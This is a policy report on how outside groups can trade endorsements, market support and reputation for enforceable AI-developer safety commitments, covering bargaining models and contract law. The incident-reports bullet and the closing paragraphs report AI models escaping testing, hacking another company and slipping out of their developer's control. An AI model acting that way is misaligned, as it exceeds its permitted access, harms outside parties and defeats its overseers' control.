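# Trading Outside Support for Binding Safety Commitments from AI Developers

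## What outside groups can offer AI developers and what they can ask for

People outside an AI company can influence how it behaves by trading their support for safety commitments. AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, want things they cannot make for themselves, such as friendly laws, paying customers and a good reputation among researchers. Academics, advocacy groups, unions, customers and voters can supply or withhold these things. This report calls them outside groups because they have no formal authority inside the developer. Some of them worry about the harm that advanced AI could do, and want safety promises that the developer cannot drop once keeping them becomes inconvenient.

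In a hypothetical case, a developer helped write a bill and wants the legislature to pass it, but legislators distrust the bill because the developer helped write it. A research group that they trust finds the bill acceptable, though it would never have campaigned for it. The group agrees to endorse the bill publicly. In exchange, the developer signs a contract that gives testers chosen by the group four weeks with every new model before release and requires the developer to pay a fixed sum for any model it releases untested.

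Support is anything an outside group can give or withhold that the developer values, such as an endorsement or an end to opposition. A binding commitment is a promise that someone other than the developer can enforce, such as a contract to carry out testing, with a penalty that makes breaking it unattractive. If the developer only announced the testing on its website, that would be a voluntary commitment, which it could change on its own. In an exchange, the group's support and the developer's commitment are each conditional on the other.

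The closest established practice is the community benefits agreement, which comes from urban planning. *Community Benefits Agreements*, by Gross, defines it as a legally binding private contract between a property company and local organisations. The company promises things like local hiring or affordable housing, and the organisations promise to support the project while it seeks government approval. Gross takes a test from American contract law that also suits AI cases. The side making a promise must seek an act from the other side in exchange, and the other side must perform that act in exchange for the promise. Few dealings between AI developers and outside groups have been that explicit.

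### What is not an exchange

Persuading a developer to make a change does not commit it to keeping that change. Suppose a researcher shows a developer that one of its safety tests is flawed, and the developer fixes the test. Neither owes the other anything afterwards, and the developer can go back to the old test next year without breaking a promise.

Support given without conditions also fails to secure new commitments. *ai safety has 12 months left*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an open letter in which hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic, a rival developer, in a standoff with the US Department of War. The letter supported limits that Anthropic had already set for itself. It may have helped Anthropic hold its position, but according to the essay, the signatories got no new promise in return. A group offering conditional support would instead give, continue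 or withdraw it depending on whether the developer kept a stated commitment.

Threats are harder to classify. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models an activist campaign against a company as a demand, a promised reward if the company meets it, and a threat of harm if the company refuses. A threat can be part of an exchange, then, if it comes with a reward. A boycott is an offer as well as a threat if its organisers say what would end it and are able to end it. If it will continue whatever the company does, it is a punishment, which may be deserved but gives the company no reason to concede anything to the organisers.

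When a group offers to stop criticising a developer, it also matters whether the group would have criticised the developer anyway. If so, the offer would leave the developer better off than it expected to be. But if the group started criticising only to have something to trade, the offer is closer to a threat, and the developer will probably treat it as one.

Developers can also apply pressure without offering anything. In early 2026 Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, withdrew two ballot measures that would have created state watchdogs over AI companies. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026), he blamed threats and intimidation, mainly from OpenAI. The company had looked into his background, found that his stepsister worked for Anthropic (a coincidence, he says), and asked California's campaign-finance watchdog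 to investigate him. If his account is right, OpenAI got both measures withdrawn without conceding anything.

### Three kinds of support

Electoral support covers ballot campaigns, endorsements of candidates or bills, and campaign money. The sponsor of a ballot measure decides whether to continue with it, an organisation decides which bill to endorse, and a donor decides where the money goes. No group can promise to deliver votes, because voters make that choice themselves. Supporters can usually withdraw up to some date, after which withdrawing has no effect. For example, a sponsor can drop a measure before it reaches the ballot, but nobody can take back an advertisement that has already run.

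Developers value this kind of support because legislation decides what they may build and what they must disclose. They may value an end to opposition more than praise. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, an account of the November 2026 elections, points out that a determined opponent can stop or weaken a federal bill far more easily than advocates can pass one. A developer that wants a bill has good reason to bargain with whoever might block it. The same applies to ballot measures. OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had each planned a California measure on chatbots, and under the measures' terms only the one with more votes would win. They merged the two in January 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). The merger spared OpenAI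 a rival campaign and the risk of losing to stricter rules.

Money is the weakest form of electoral support that most outside groups can offer. Public First, a political network that favours stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections by its own count, and NDTV Profit puts the spending of its rival Leading the Future at $54 million or more. Anthropic partly funds Public First, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million. An ordinary advocacy group cannot match these sums. It may instead have a reputation that doesn't hurt candidates, which the industry perhaps lacks, since two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI will harm society more than it helps. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes the New York politician Alex Bores, who called alliance with the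 worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Bores is hardly neutral, since Leading the Future had put $8 million towards his defeat in a primary. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, many of them in safe seats, so the results don't settle whether industry money helps or hurts.

Market support covers purchasing, boycotts and investment. Customers control their own spending and can withdraw it quickly, because rival developers sell similar products and switching is easy. But losing one subscriber barely affects a company with millions, so purchasing gives leverage only when someone organises many customers or when a single customer is very large, such as a government department. Investors can attach conditions before they pay, but selling their shares to someone else later takes no money back from the company. At the leading developers' current valuations, few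 outside groups could buy a stake large enough to give them influence.

Researchers' willingness to work for a developer also fits best under market support. A staff researcher with no authority over company policy is in much the same position as an outsider, though the company would feel the loss sooner. *ai safety has 12 months left* treats this willingness as a real source of leverage, but only while demand for talent greatly exceeds supply. Once a developer can easily replace the people who leave, threatening to leave gives researchers no leverage. There is some sign that staff opinion matters, though the example concerns a donation rather than a safety commitment. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more ambitious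 step, a pledge by researchers at the leading companies to pause their work if certain conditions are met. The proposal is at an early stage and leaves open whether researchers would accept any version of it.

Reputational support covers endorsement, research collaboration and public criticism. Even a very small group can offer a lot of it if the group has a strong reputation. It gives a developer credibility that the developer cannot give itself. Gross quotes Gavin Newsom, then mayor of San Francisco, as saying that bringing labour and community groups to the table had "built trust, support, and credibility" for a large building project in a poor neighbourhood. The value of a friendly group also depends on the unfriendly ones. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a study of how companies and activists deal with each other, describes how pressure on the office-supplies retailer Staples from the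 more confrontational Rainforest Action Network made Greenpeace a more appealing partner. A moderate AI safety group may likewise owe some of its bargaining power to people who want no deal at all. Those people have little to trade themselves. Gross similarly says that residents who simply oppose a building project gain nothing by negotiating.

A group can end a collaboration or resume its criticism whenever it likes, but an endorsement is harder to take back. Retracting it may embarrass the developer, but if the bill has already passed, the developer has had most of the benefit. Gross describes the same weakness in community benefits agreements, where the local organisations do their part before the project wins approval and the companies that arrive later may have little need of them. Either side can renege by taking the benefit of the exchange and then not doing its own part, but the side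 that performs last, which is the developer in the invented case, has the better opportunity.

### What a group can ask for

Most requests to developers fall under one of six headings.

- Testing by outsiders before release. In the invented case, testers whom the group chooses get four weeks with each new model.
- Incident reports. The developer agrees to notify a named body within a few days when one of its models does serious harm or escapes its controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes an event that any such clause ought to cover: OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.
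- Audits. The measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged would make AI systems undergo independent audits for risks to children, with the results going to California's attorney general.
- Security measures. The developer agrees to guard its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to a stated standard, and to hire an outside firm each year to try to steal them.
- Conditions for pausing. The developer agrees to stop training a model if a named test shows that it can, say, break into computer networks unaided, and to resume only with an agreed safeguard in place. It may well refuse to do this unless its rivals do the same.
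- Backing for a law. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law that it had earlier opposed. The occasion that Constantin gives is the hack, so this is an example of what a group might ask for and not evidence that anyone traded for it.

Some of these requests are easier for an outsider to check than others. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, suggests asking how hard it would be for an AI company to send a given signal without doing what it stands for. Outside testing is hard to fake because the testers know whether they had their four weeks. Public support for a law is easy to see, but a company can still lobby against the law in private. A security promise is easy to fake unless someone from outside can inspect, and incident reports depend on the developer's willingness to report on itself.

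### The forms a commitment can take

The developer can make the same promise in several forms, and the form determines who can release the developer from it. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The developer, at any time | Nobody |
| Published policy | The developer, by whatever procedure it has set for itself | Usually nobody outside, though a regulator may act if the policy misleads people |
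| Contract | The developer and the other party together | The other party, in court |
| Corporate charter | Directors and shareholders, under company law | Usually shareholders; for a charity, the attorney general |
| Undertaking to a public official | The developer, with the official's consent | The official |
| Statute | The legislature | Whichever officials or private parties the statute names |

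Some of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are plain statements of intent. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes one in which the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It is hard to imagine what would count as breaking that commitment. Rosenstock holds that such statements cannot on their own signal ethical intent, because a company can make them without changing what it does. A published policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is usually much more specific about which safeguards the company will apply and when, but it lasts only as long as the company's leadership wants it to.

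When a developer makes a commitment to a public official, the power to enforce it belongs to that official, who may not share the outside group's priorities. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions from OpenAI, including that safety "will be prioritized". One precise term required the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the foundation did so about six weeks before the deadline. A critics' website, *OpenAI Report Card*, has graded the company against the memorandum that records the terms, but only the attorney general can act on those grades.

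A statute is the hardest form of commitment for a developer to escape, but also the hardest for an outside group to obtain, because only legislators can enact it. The developer can promise to support a bill or negotiate over its text. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI negotiated over the text of the California chatbot law. A state statute is also vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

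The order in the table is only a rough guide, because a strong form of commitment can contain weak wording. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) examines an enforceable twenty-year contract between the city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and the owners of three planned AI data centres. The owners put up a $10 million letter of credit, and the city draws payments from it if they miss the clean energy target. But they need only "reasonably maximize" the rainwater they capture, and a city that went to court over that clause would first have to persuade a judge of what "reasonably" means. The energy clause is also weaker than it looks, since the owners can meet it by buying renewable energy credits.

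## When a bargain is possible and when a promise is kept

An AI developer and an outside group will both freely agree to trade the developer's safety commitment for the group's support only if each values what it gets more than what it gives up.

Suppose the research group's endorsement of the bill is worth $100 million to the developer, and endorsing it costs the group the equivalent of $20 million in staff time and lost goodwill from allies who dislike the bill. The developer can then afford a testing promise that costs it up to $100 million, and the group should accept any promise it values at more than $20 million.

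### How outside options divide the gain

The figure of 100 assumes that the developer has nobody else to turn to. Suppose instead that a second, less respected group would endorse the bill and ask for nothing, and that the developer values this endorsement at 70. The research group's endorsement is then worth only 30 more, so the developer will give up at most 30 to get it. The second group's endorsement is the developer's outside option, meaning what it gets if it and the research group fail to agree. The research group has outside options too. If a legislator with a stricter bill would give it most of what it wants, it should turn down a weak promise from the developer.

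These alternatives set the limits of the bargain. Where the two sides settle within those limits depends largely on which side can more easily wait. A developer whose bill comes to a vote on Friday is in a weak position to bargain, and so is a group whose donors want a result by the end of the year.

A group that would endorse the bill anyway can't get a commitment in return, because the developer already expects the full 100 without signing anything. This is a problem for groups that judge bills on their merits, since the better the bill is, the less anyone will believe a threat to withhold support. Such a group could commit itself in advance, for example by announcing that it never endorses a company's bill unless the company accepts outside testing. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research on how people make their promises credible, quotes Thomas Schelling's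 remark that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". But the group will then sometimes have to stay silent about a good bill, and if it makes one exception, developers will expect another.

### Deals that rest on a threat

A group can also get more by threatening harm. In the model of Baron and Diermeier, a company gives in to an activist's demand if

cost of giving in ≤ reward for giving in + harm from refusing.

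If the research group offers an endorsement worth 100 to the developer and threatens a hostile campaign that would cost the developer 50, the developer will accept a promise costing up to 150. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist knows this and raises its demand until the company barely prefers to give in. The company ends up worse off than if the activist had left it alone, by the full amount of the threatened harm. Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion, which seems a fair description of the arithmetic whether or not the cause is good.

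They also explain why activists threaten more often than they reward. Rewards can be expensive to provide, since a seal of approval may need continuous monitoring, and customers may not care about the seal. Activists also pick companies that are likely to give in, so they can make large threats and probably never bear the expense of carrying them out.

Threatening AI developers in general could make some of them more hostile to safety laws. A company that expects to be threatened wants to look stubborn, and it can do this by fighting lawsuits and opposing regulation.

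In Baron and Diermeier's model, the company changes its practices once it accepts the demand. The model therefore explains when a developer will make a promise, but leaves out the possibility that the developer will later break it.

### Signing and then reneging

The cost to the developer of keeping its promise of four weeks' testing varies. Suppose the delay costs 40 in ordinary conditions, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival pulls ahead, in which case it costs 300 in lost customers and investment. The expected cost of always keeping the promise is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 300 = 118. That is more than the endorsement is worth, so the developer refuses a fully binding promise.

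Now suppose the developer can drop the promise without being blamed whenever a rival is ahead. In ordinary conditions it still keeps the promise, because the embarrassment of breaking it for no good reason would exceed 40. The expected loss is only 0.7 × 40 = 28, so the developer signs, then drops the promise if a rival pulls ahead.

The group might respond by asking for a penalty of 150 for every model released untested. In ordinary conditions the developer would test, since the delay costs it only 40. When a rival is ahead, the delay costs 300, so it would skip testing and pay the penalty. Its expected cost is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 150 = 73, so it signs, but it still breaks its promise when testing matters most.

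| Promise | Cost in ordinary conditions (70%) | Cost when a rival is ahead (30%) | Expected cost | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always kept | 40 | 300 | 118 | Refuses to sign |
| Breakable for free when a rival is ahead | 40 | 0 | 28 | Signs, and reneges if a rival is ahead |
| Breakable for a penalty of 150 | 40 | 150 | 73 | Signs, and pays the penalty if a rival is ahead |

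The group learns very little from a developer's readiness to sign, and a refusal need not mean bad faith. A developer that takes the unpenalised promise seriously counts its cost as 118 and refuses, while one that already plans to break it in a race counts 28 and signs. Rosenstock makes the related point that costly signals of good intent may be incompatible with competitive success.

The deal with the penalty may also be bad for the group. Suppose the group values the testing at 10 in ordinary conditions and at 200 when the developer is rushing to catch a rival, because a rushed model is more likely to be dangerous. A promise that the developer always keeps is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 67 to the group, well above the 20 it loses by endorsing. A promise that the developer keeps only in ordinary conditions is worth 7, so the group loses by signing. If the group receives the penalty, it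 also expects 45 in cash, which more than covers its loss, but the money does not make an untested model safer. Getting paid whenever the developer skips a test also gives the group a conflict of interest.

### The condition for keeping a promise

By the time the developer decides whether to keep its promise, it already has the endorsement. It cannot lose the 100, so the 100 plays no part in the decision. It compares what keeping the promise costs now with what breaking it costs from now on, and keeps the promise if

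penalty + lost future support ≥ cost of keeping the promise.

Future support here means whatever the group and any other observers would have given later but will now withhold. It should be counted net of anything the developer would have had to do to earn it.

Raub gets a version of this condition from a simple game. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then either honours the trust or abuses it for a larger gain. If they play only once and nothing else binds the second player, he will abuse the trust, so the first player never offers it and both do worse than if it had been offered and honoured. If the second player can first put up something that he forfeits by cheating, and it is worth more to him than the extra gain from cheating, he will honour the trust, and the first player will offer it because she knows this.

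In the invented case, the penalty for breaking the promise is 150, but keeping it when a rival is ahead costs the developer 300. Raising the penalty would not solve this, because the most the developer will agree to is 240 (28 + 0.3 × 240 = 100), and it would still rather pay 240 than 300. Any penalty large enough to make it keep the promise when a rival is ahead would also make it refuse to sign.

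So the group has to change something else. It could ask for a shorter test. If that test cost the developer only 200 when a rival is ahead, always keeping the promise would cost 28 + 0.3 × 200 = 88 on average. The developer would sign that agreement with a penalty of 200 and keep its word. A one-week test that the developer runs even when a rival is ahead may well be worth more than a four-week test that it would skip in that situation.

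The group could also offer more. Future support is especially useful because it makes the developer more willing both to sign and to keep its promise, whereas a penalty alone makes the promise harder to break but the deal less attractive to sign. Suppose the developer expects later support worth 150 if it keeps its promise. The total on offer is now 250 against an expected cost of 118, so it signs. When a rival pulls ahead, breaking the promise would mean a penalty of 150 and the loss of 150 in support. The total of 300 is just enough to make the developer keep its promise.

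A threat can get a developer to sign a promise, but it does not make the developer keep it. If the developer would lose 50 by refusing, it would sign even the promise that is always kept, because it would lose only 18 on the exchange. The contract would still need a penalty of about 300 to stop the developer from breaking the promise afterwards.

### Ways to make a promise hold

The simplest precaution is to give the support in stages. The group might endorse the state bill now and, if the testing has gone ahead, a similar federal bill next year. Support not yet given counts as future support in the condition above. In the invented case this isn't enough to deter reneging, because even if the group held back the whole 100, the developer would lose only 250 by reneging when a rival is ahead. But the group would at least keep whatever it had not yet given.

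Staged support also leaves the group with less to withhold after each instalment, and nothing after the last. The group could hold back the last instalment until the developer has finished its part, but then the developer has to trust the group to deliver it. And a promise to test every new model has no end date, so the support would have to continue for as long as the developer releases models. Some kinds of support, such as a single endorsement, can't be split up at all.

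The developer can also put something valuable at risk before it receives the support, which economists call posting a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, contrasts such commitments, which two parties make to each other to protect an exchange, with threats, which one party makes on its own to get an advantage. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house near his new workplace before the employer decides whether to pay for his training. Leaving early would mean moving again, so the employer can be more confident that he will stay. An AI developer could similarly place money with an independent bank that would pay it out if the developer broke its commitment, much like the letter of credit behind the Lancaster data-centre contract.

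The hostage has to be large, though, and like any other penalty it is subject to the ceiling of 240. Raub admits that in his simplest model a person would willingly post a hostage of any size, which seems implausible. The model gives this result because honouring trust always leaves that person better off than having no deal. In the invented case, honouring the promise can leave the developer much worse off than no deal, so it refuses to post a large hostage.

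A hostage's effectiveness also depends on who holds it and what they would do with it. If the holder would rather avoid a dispute than collect, the developer has little to fear from breaking its promise, but a holder that badly wants the money has a reason to claim a breach that never happened. Ideally the hostage is worth a lot to the developer and very little to whoever holds it. A developer could also lose its deposit through bad luck, for example because the group's testers fell ill.

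Asking for a large hostage can be useful even when the developer refuses, because the refusal tells the group that the developer expects to be tempted to break its promise. Suppose another developer privately believes that a rival has only a 10 per cent chance of pulling ahead. Its expected cost of always keeping the promise is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 300 = 66, so it would accept the penalty of 300 that the developer in the main example turns down.

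When the two sides deal repeatedly, the prospect of future business replaces the hostage as the reason to keep a promise. A developer that wants the group's support on next year's bill has a reason to keep its word this year, and a stronger one if other groups hear about its conduct and respond too. Raub warns that this fails when someone has a "golden opportunity", a single chance to cheat that is worth more than all the future cooperation they would lose.

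A safety promise is hardest for an AI developer to keep when a rival is ahead, which may also be when future support looks least valuable. A company that fears dropping out of the race will not care much about an endorsement two years from now, and one that expects to win outright may think it will soon need no endorsements. Repeated dealing is probably good at protecting routine promises, such as publishing a report on time, but bad at protecting a promise to delay a model that could decide the race.

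### Promises that depend on rivals

The remedies so far make breaking the promise worse for the developer. The developer also loses less by keeping the promise if its rivals make the same one. Suppose the main rivals also accept four weeks of testing, and that this lowers the chance of one of them pulling ahead from 30 to 10 per cent. The developer now loses 66 on average by always keeping the promise, and it would sign even with a penalty of 300.

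A company that has made a concession has its own reasons to want rivals to do the same. Baron and Diermeier describe the Rainforest Action Network's campaign against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects. After Citigroup gave in, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the campaign's next two targets, and urge them to make similar changes. The activists accepted. Bank of America conceded immediately, while JP Morgan Chase held out for a year. We can't tell how much Prince's offer mattered, since both banks were facing a campaign anyway.

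*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models conditional promises between AI developers. Two developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. At each step they can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

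When the risk of disaster is high, developers choose safety out of self-interest, and when it is low, they all do better by rushing. In between, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each gains by rushing. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, this middle range covers disaster risks of roughly 33 to 78 per cent, according to the formulas given by Han and colleagues.

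Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one of them then skips precautions, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that declines to promise can rush without punishment. In the lower part of the middle range, the best strategy is to promise, be careful if the other developer promises too, punish cheating, and rush if the other developer refuses. Unsafe behaviour becomes rarer than under punishment alone. But when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers start to make the promise and ignore it.

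This is encouraging for conditional promises, with the large caveat that the model includes only losses to the developers themselves. A disaster wipes out the reckless winner's gains and hurts nobody else, so rushing can count as good for society at a disaster risk of, say, 25 per cent. An outside group that worries about harm to the public would want precautions at far lower risks. The model is better evidence about how developers might enforce promises against each other than about which promises they should make.

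Conditional promises also give every developer an excuse not to act. If the promise lapses whenever any major rival refuses to make it, a single holdout releases all the others, and a holdout becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. A developer that is confident somebody will refuse can make a very generous conditional promise without expecting to have to keep it. The parties must also be able to check on each other, or a rumour that a rival has cheated will be enough to end the arrangement.

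### Whether the group can keep its side

The developer also has reason to doubt that the group will deliver its support. If it sees only an even chance of that, support that would have been worth 100 is worth 50. It will still sign a promise it can break without penalty, because it loses only 28 by signing, but it won't sign the one with a penalty, which would lose it 73. A group that developers don't trust will therefore get weak promises, even from a developer that would have kept a strong one.

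Baron and Diermeier assume in their basic model that the activist follows through to protect its reputation. This assumption is partly justified, because an activist organisation typically runs many campaigns while a company may face only a few, so the activist has more chances to build a reputation and more to lose by damaging it. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, even though significant change looked unlikely early on. Its persistence gave other companies reason to believe its threats.

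A promise to stop is harder to believe. Baron and Diermeier show that when the activist can't make a credible one, improving practices early only gives the activist a higher starting point for its next demand, so the company does nothing. If the company expects the activist to ask for more after winning, it will fight the campaign from the start. When the activist can credibly promise to leave the company alone, the company may choose to improve without any campaign. In a version of the model with simple cost functions, the company can avoid a campaign by making less than half of the change the campaign would have demanded, because the activist saves the expense of a fight it might lose.

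Even honest leaders may not control their supporters. The organisers of a boycott can announce that it is over, but they cannot make customers come back, and some members may consider the deal a betrayal and carry on. A group can more safely trade things its own board decides, such as an endorsement or a lawsuit. If it wants to trade the end of a boycott, it could first show that it has some control, perhaps by calling a short pause and letting the developer see whether customers return.

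Other groups can undermine the bargain by settling for less, as in the example where a free endorsement cut the research group's bargaining power from 100 to 30. They can also keep attacking the developer after the deal, so that it makes its commitment without getting the peace it bargained for. Baron and Diermeier also mention this second danger, noting that one activist's promise does not bind the next activist.

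A hostile group can also help a moderate one, as in the Staples case. In an online experiment, *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* found that the more harm a confrontational activist could do, the more companies offered to a cooperative activist whose partnership would keep the confrontational one away. If AI safety moderates can't offer a developer any protection from the people to their left and right who want no deal, the developer has less reason to make concessions to them.

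Votes are the hardest kind of support for a group to deliver, because people vote in secret and nobody can check who followed the group's advice. Legislators vote in public, but their promises are hard to rely on when one side has to vote first. Suppose a legislator agrees to support a developer's bill this spring if the developer's allies support her safety bill in the autumn. Once the first bill has passed, those allies have little reason to vote for the second, and by the autumn some of them may have lost their seats. Putting both measures in one bill solves this problem, but a later legislature can still repeal either measure.

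### When a regulator might act instead

The discussion so far has assumed that nothing further happens if a group and a developer fail to agree. In practice, a government may be considering a law on the same subject, which changes what a voluntary deal is worth. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a company that can regulate itself, an activist that can boycott it, and a regulator that can impose rules.

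Without a regulator, a boycott hurts both sides, and each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up. Shell gave in to Greenpeace in 1995 after two months of protests over its plan to sink an old oil-storage platform, during which sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 per cent. Oddly, in Egorov and Harstad's model a boycott is more likely to succeed when the activist cares less about the issue. A devoted activist will keep boycotting even if the company is unlikely to concede, so in equilibrium the company concedes more slowly. This result depends on both sides being exactly indifferent between quitting and continuing, and the model has other equilibria in which one side gives up at once. Egorov and Harstad trace the result to the activist's inability to commit to a long boycott in advance, so it does not imply that activists should care less.

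When a regulator is present, both it and the company prefer self-regulation because it is cheaper to run, so the regulator holds off, hoping that the company will act. The company takes advantage of this and delays. If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator would step in immediately. The option to self-regulate therefore helps the company and hurts the activist. A boycott can still be worthwhile, but mainly because it makes public regulation more likely. Egorov and Harstad cite Nestlé, where years of boycotts over its marketing of infant formula produced no credible voluntary change but led governments to intervene. In the published version, Egorov and Harstad (2017) say that their predictions fit a broader pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe.

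Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that companies can deliberately adopt modest rules of their own to head off stricter public ones. A safety group that endorses such rules may help delay the law it would have preferred. Before signing, the group should count the chance of that law as part of its outside option.

Egorov and Harstad also assume that self-regulation is irreversible. For AI developers this is in doubt, and relaxing the assumption makes the voluntary deal look worse for the group. If legislators hold off because of a promise that the developer later breaks, the group loses time on the law and gets no lasting commitment. Legislators who can see from the start that the promise is breakable have less reason to wait.

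## How law can bind a developer, and the limits it sets on supporters

American courts enforce a promise as a contract only if the person who made it got something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. If a developer announces on its website that outsiders will test every new model, nobody has given it anything for the announcement, so nobody can sue for breach of contract if the testing stops. Developers also often reserve the right to change such policies, and a promise that its maker can withdraw at will is not enforceable as a contract.

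In the invented case, the research group's endorsement supplies the consideration. Courts rarely ask whether the two sides exchanged things of equal value, so an endorsement that takes an afternoon to write can be consideration for a testing promise that costs the developer millions. The endorsement counts even if the group already liked the bill, as long as it had no duty to endorse it. But an endorsement made in March can't be consideration for a promise the grateful developer makes in April, so the group needs the developer's signature before it says anything in public.

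A group that has already acted on a bare promise may be able to enforce it under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. For example, the group might drop a lawsuit because the developer publicly promised testing. A court can enforce that promise if the developer should have expected the group to rely on it and if letting the developer break it would be unjust. But the group would have to show that it reasonably relied on a statement the developer could revise, and it might recover only what it lost by relying.

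The group can promise to endorse the bill, but it should not promise that the bill will pass. Many states forbid paying lobbyists by results, and in Trist v. Child (1874) the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract that gave a lobbyist a share of any money he persuaded Congress to pay. The group can usually promise lawfully to stop criticising the developer in public, but it cannot lawfully promise to hide evidence from investigators.

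### What a court can do about a breach

Courts normally award the injured party the money it lost through the breach, and that party must prove the amount with reasonable certainty. The group loses no money when the developer releases an untested model, and if the model does serious harm, the losses fall on other people. The group might recover some of what it spent on the endorsement, but in the invented case that is only part of $20 million, much of which was goodwill among its allies. That is too little to deter a developer that saves $300 million by skipping the test.

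The parties can instead write a sum into the contract. Courts uphold agreed damages that reasonably estimate a loss that is hard to measure, and strike down a sum meant to punish. That is a problem for the penalties of 150 to 300 in the last section, which were chosen to deter the developer without regard to the group's losses. California law is fairly favorable to such clauses, since outside consumer contracts the party attacking the clause must show that it was unreasonable when the contract was made. Even so, $200 million payable to a group with a budget of $5 million would probably look like punishment. A safer sum would reflect the cost of dealing with a breach. If the developer skips the test, for example, someone has to test the model after release and warn its users, which might cost $20 million. A court would probably accept that figure, but it would not deter a developer in a race.

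A court order to perform is more promising. Judges give such orders when money can't make up for the breach, so the group's lack of measurable loss helps it here. In the invented case, the developer would accept the risk of such an order for the shorter test from the last section, but not for the four-week one.

Judges are more willing to forbid something than to order two parties into a long collaboration that the court would have to supervise. So the contract should say that the developer will not release a model until the testers have had the agreed time to test it. The group must also act fast, because once a developer has published a model's weights, no court order can retrieve them. To get an emergency order, the group has to show that it will probably win and that the harm would be hard to undo. The court will usually also require the group to provide security to cover the developer's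 losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a week's delay could cost the developer $200 million, few advocacy groups could afford the security. The contract can set a low limit on the security, but a judge need not follow it.

Arbitration, in which the parties choose a private judge, avoids some of these problems. The parties can pick someone who understands AI testing, require a ruling within two days and waive the requirement to post security. Federal law lets a court overturn the ruling only on narrow grounds. The Bangladesh Accord, a factory-safety agreement between unions and clothing brands, also relied on arbitration. An arbitrator can't force a developer to obey, so the group may still have to go to court to enforce the ruling. Arbitration is also usually confidential, which protects the reputation of a developer that loses, so the contract should make the rulings public.

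If a third party holds the money, the group doesn't have to collect it from the developer. Under a letter of credit, like the one in the Lancaster data-centre contract, the bank pays when it receives a specified document, such as the monitor's certificate that the developer skipped a test. The developer could still argue that the sum was a punishment, but it would have to sue to get the money back after the bank had paid. The bank could pay an independent testing fund instead of the group, so that the group would not gain financially from finding a breach.

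A contract can also give enforcement rights to someone who did not sign it. California lets a person enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit until the parties cancel it. This could help groups with little to trade, because a large customer could make outside testing a condition of its own contract with the developer and name a research group as a beneficiary. The contract has to be explicit about this, because courts generally treat the public as an incidental beneficiary with no right to sue. A clause "for the benefit of humanity" would probably give no outsider that right. The contract should also bar the customer and the developer from cancelling the group's rights.

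### When a broken promise is deception

A published promise can have legal force without a contract, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. These are statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Nonnecke (2023) argues in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that this ban gives some force to the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House. The companies promised to test their systems and report on them, and the Federal Trade Commission could use the resulting documents as evidence.

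The argument is sound but applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Only the commission can sue under the Act, so an outside group can complain to the commission but cannot force it to take action. A developer that honestly promises testing and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. The commission has a better case if the developer never meant to test, or kept advertising the tests after it stopped running them. The commission also needs a specific statement to check against the facts, and a promise to "empower" a safety team is too vague. But if the commission wins an order, it typically lasts twenty years, and violating it brings civil penalties.

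States have similar laws, and California used its own on 16 November 2026 to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, as the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

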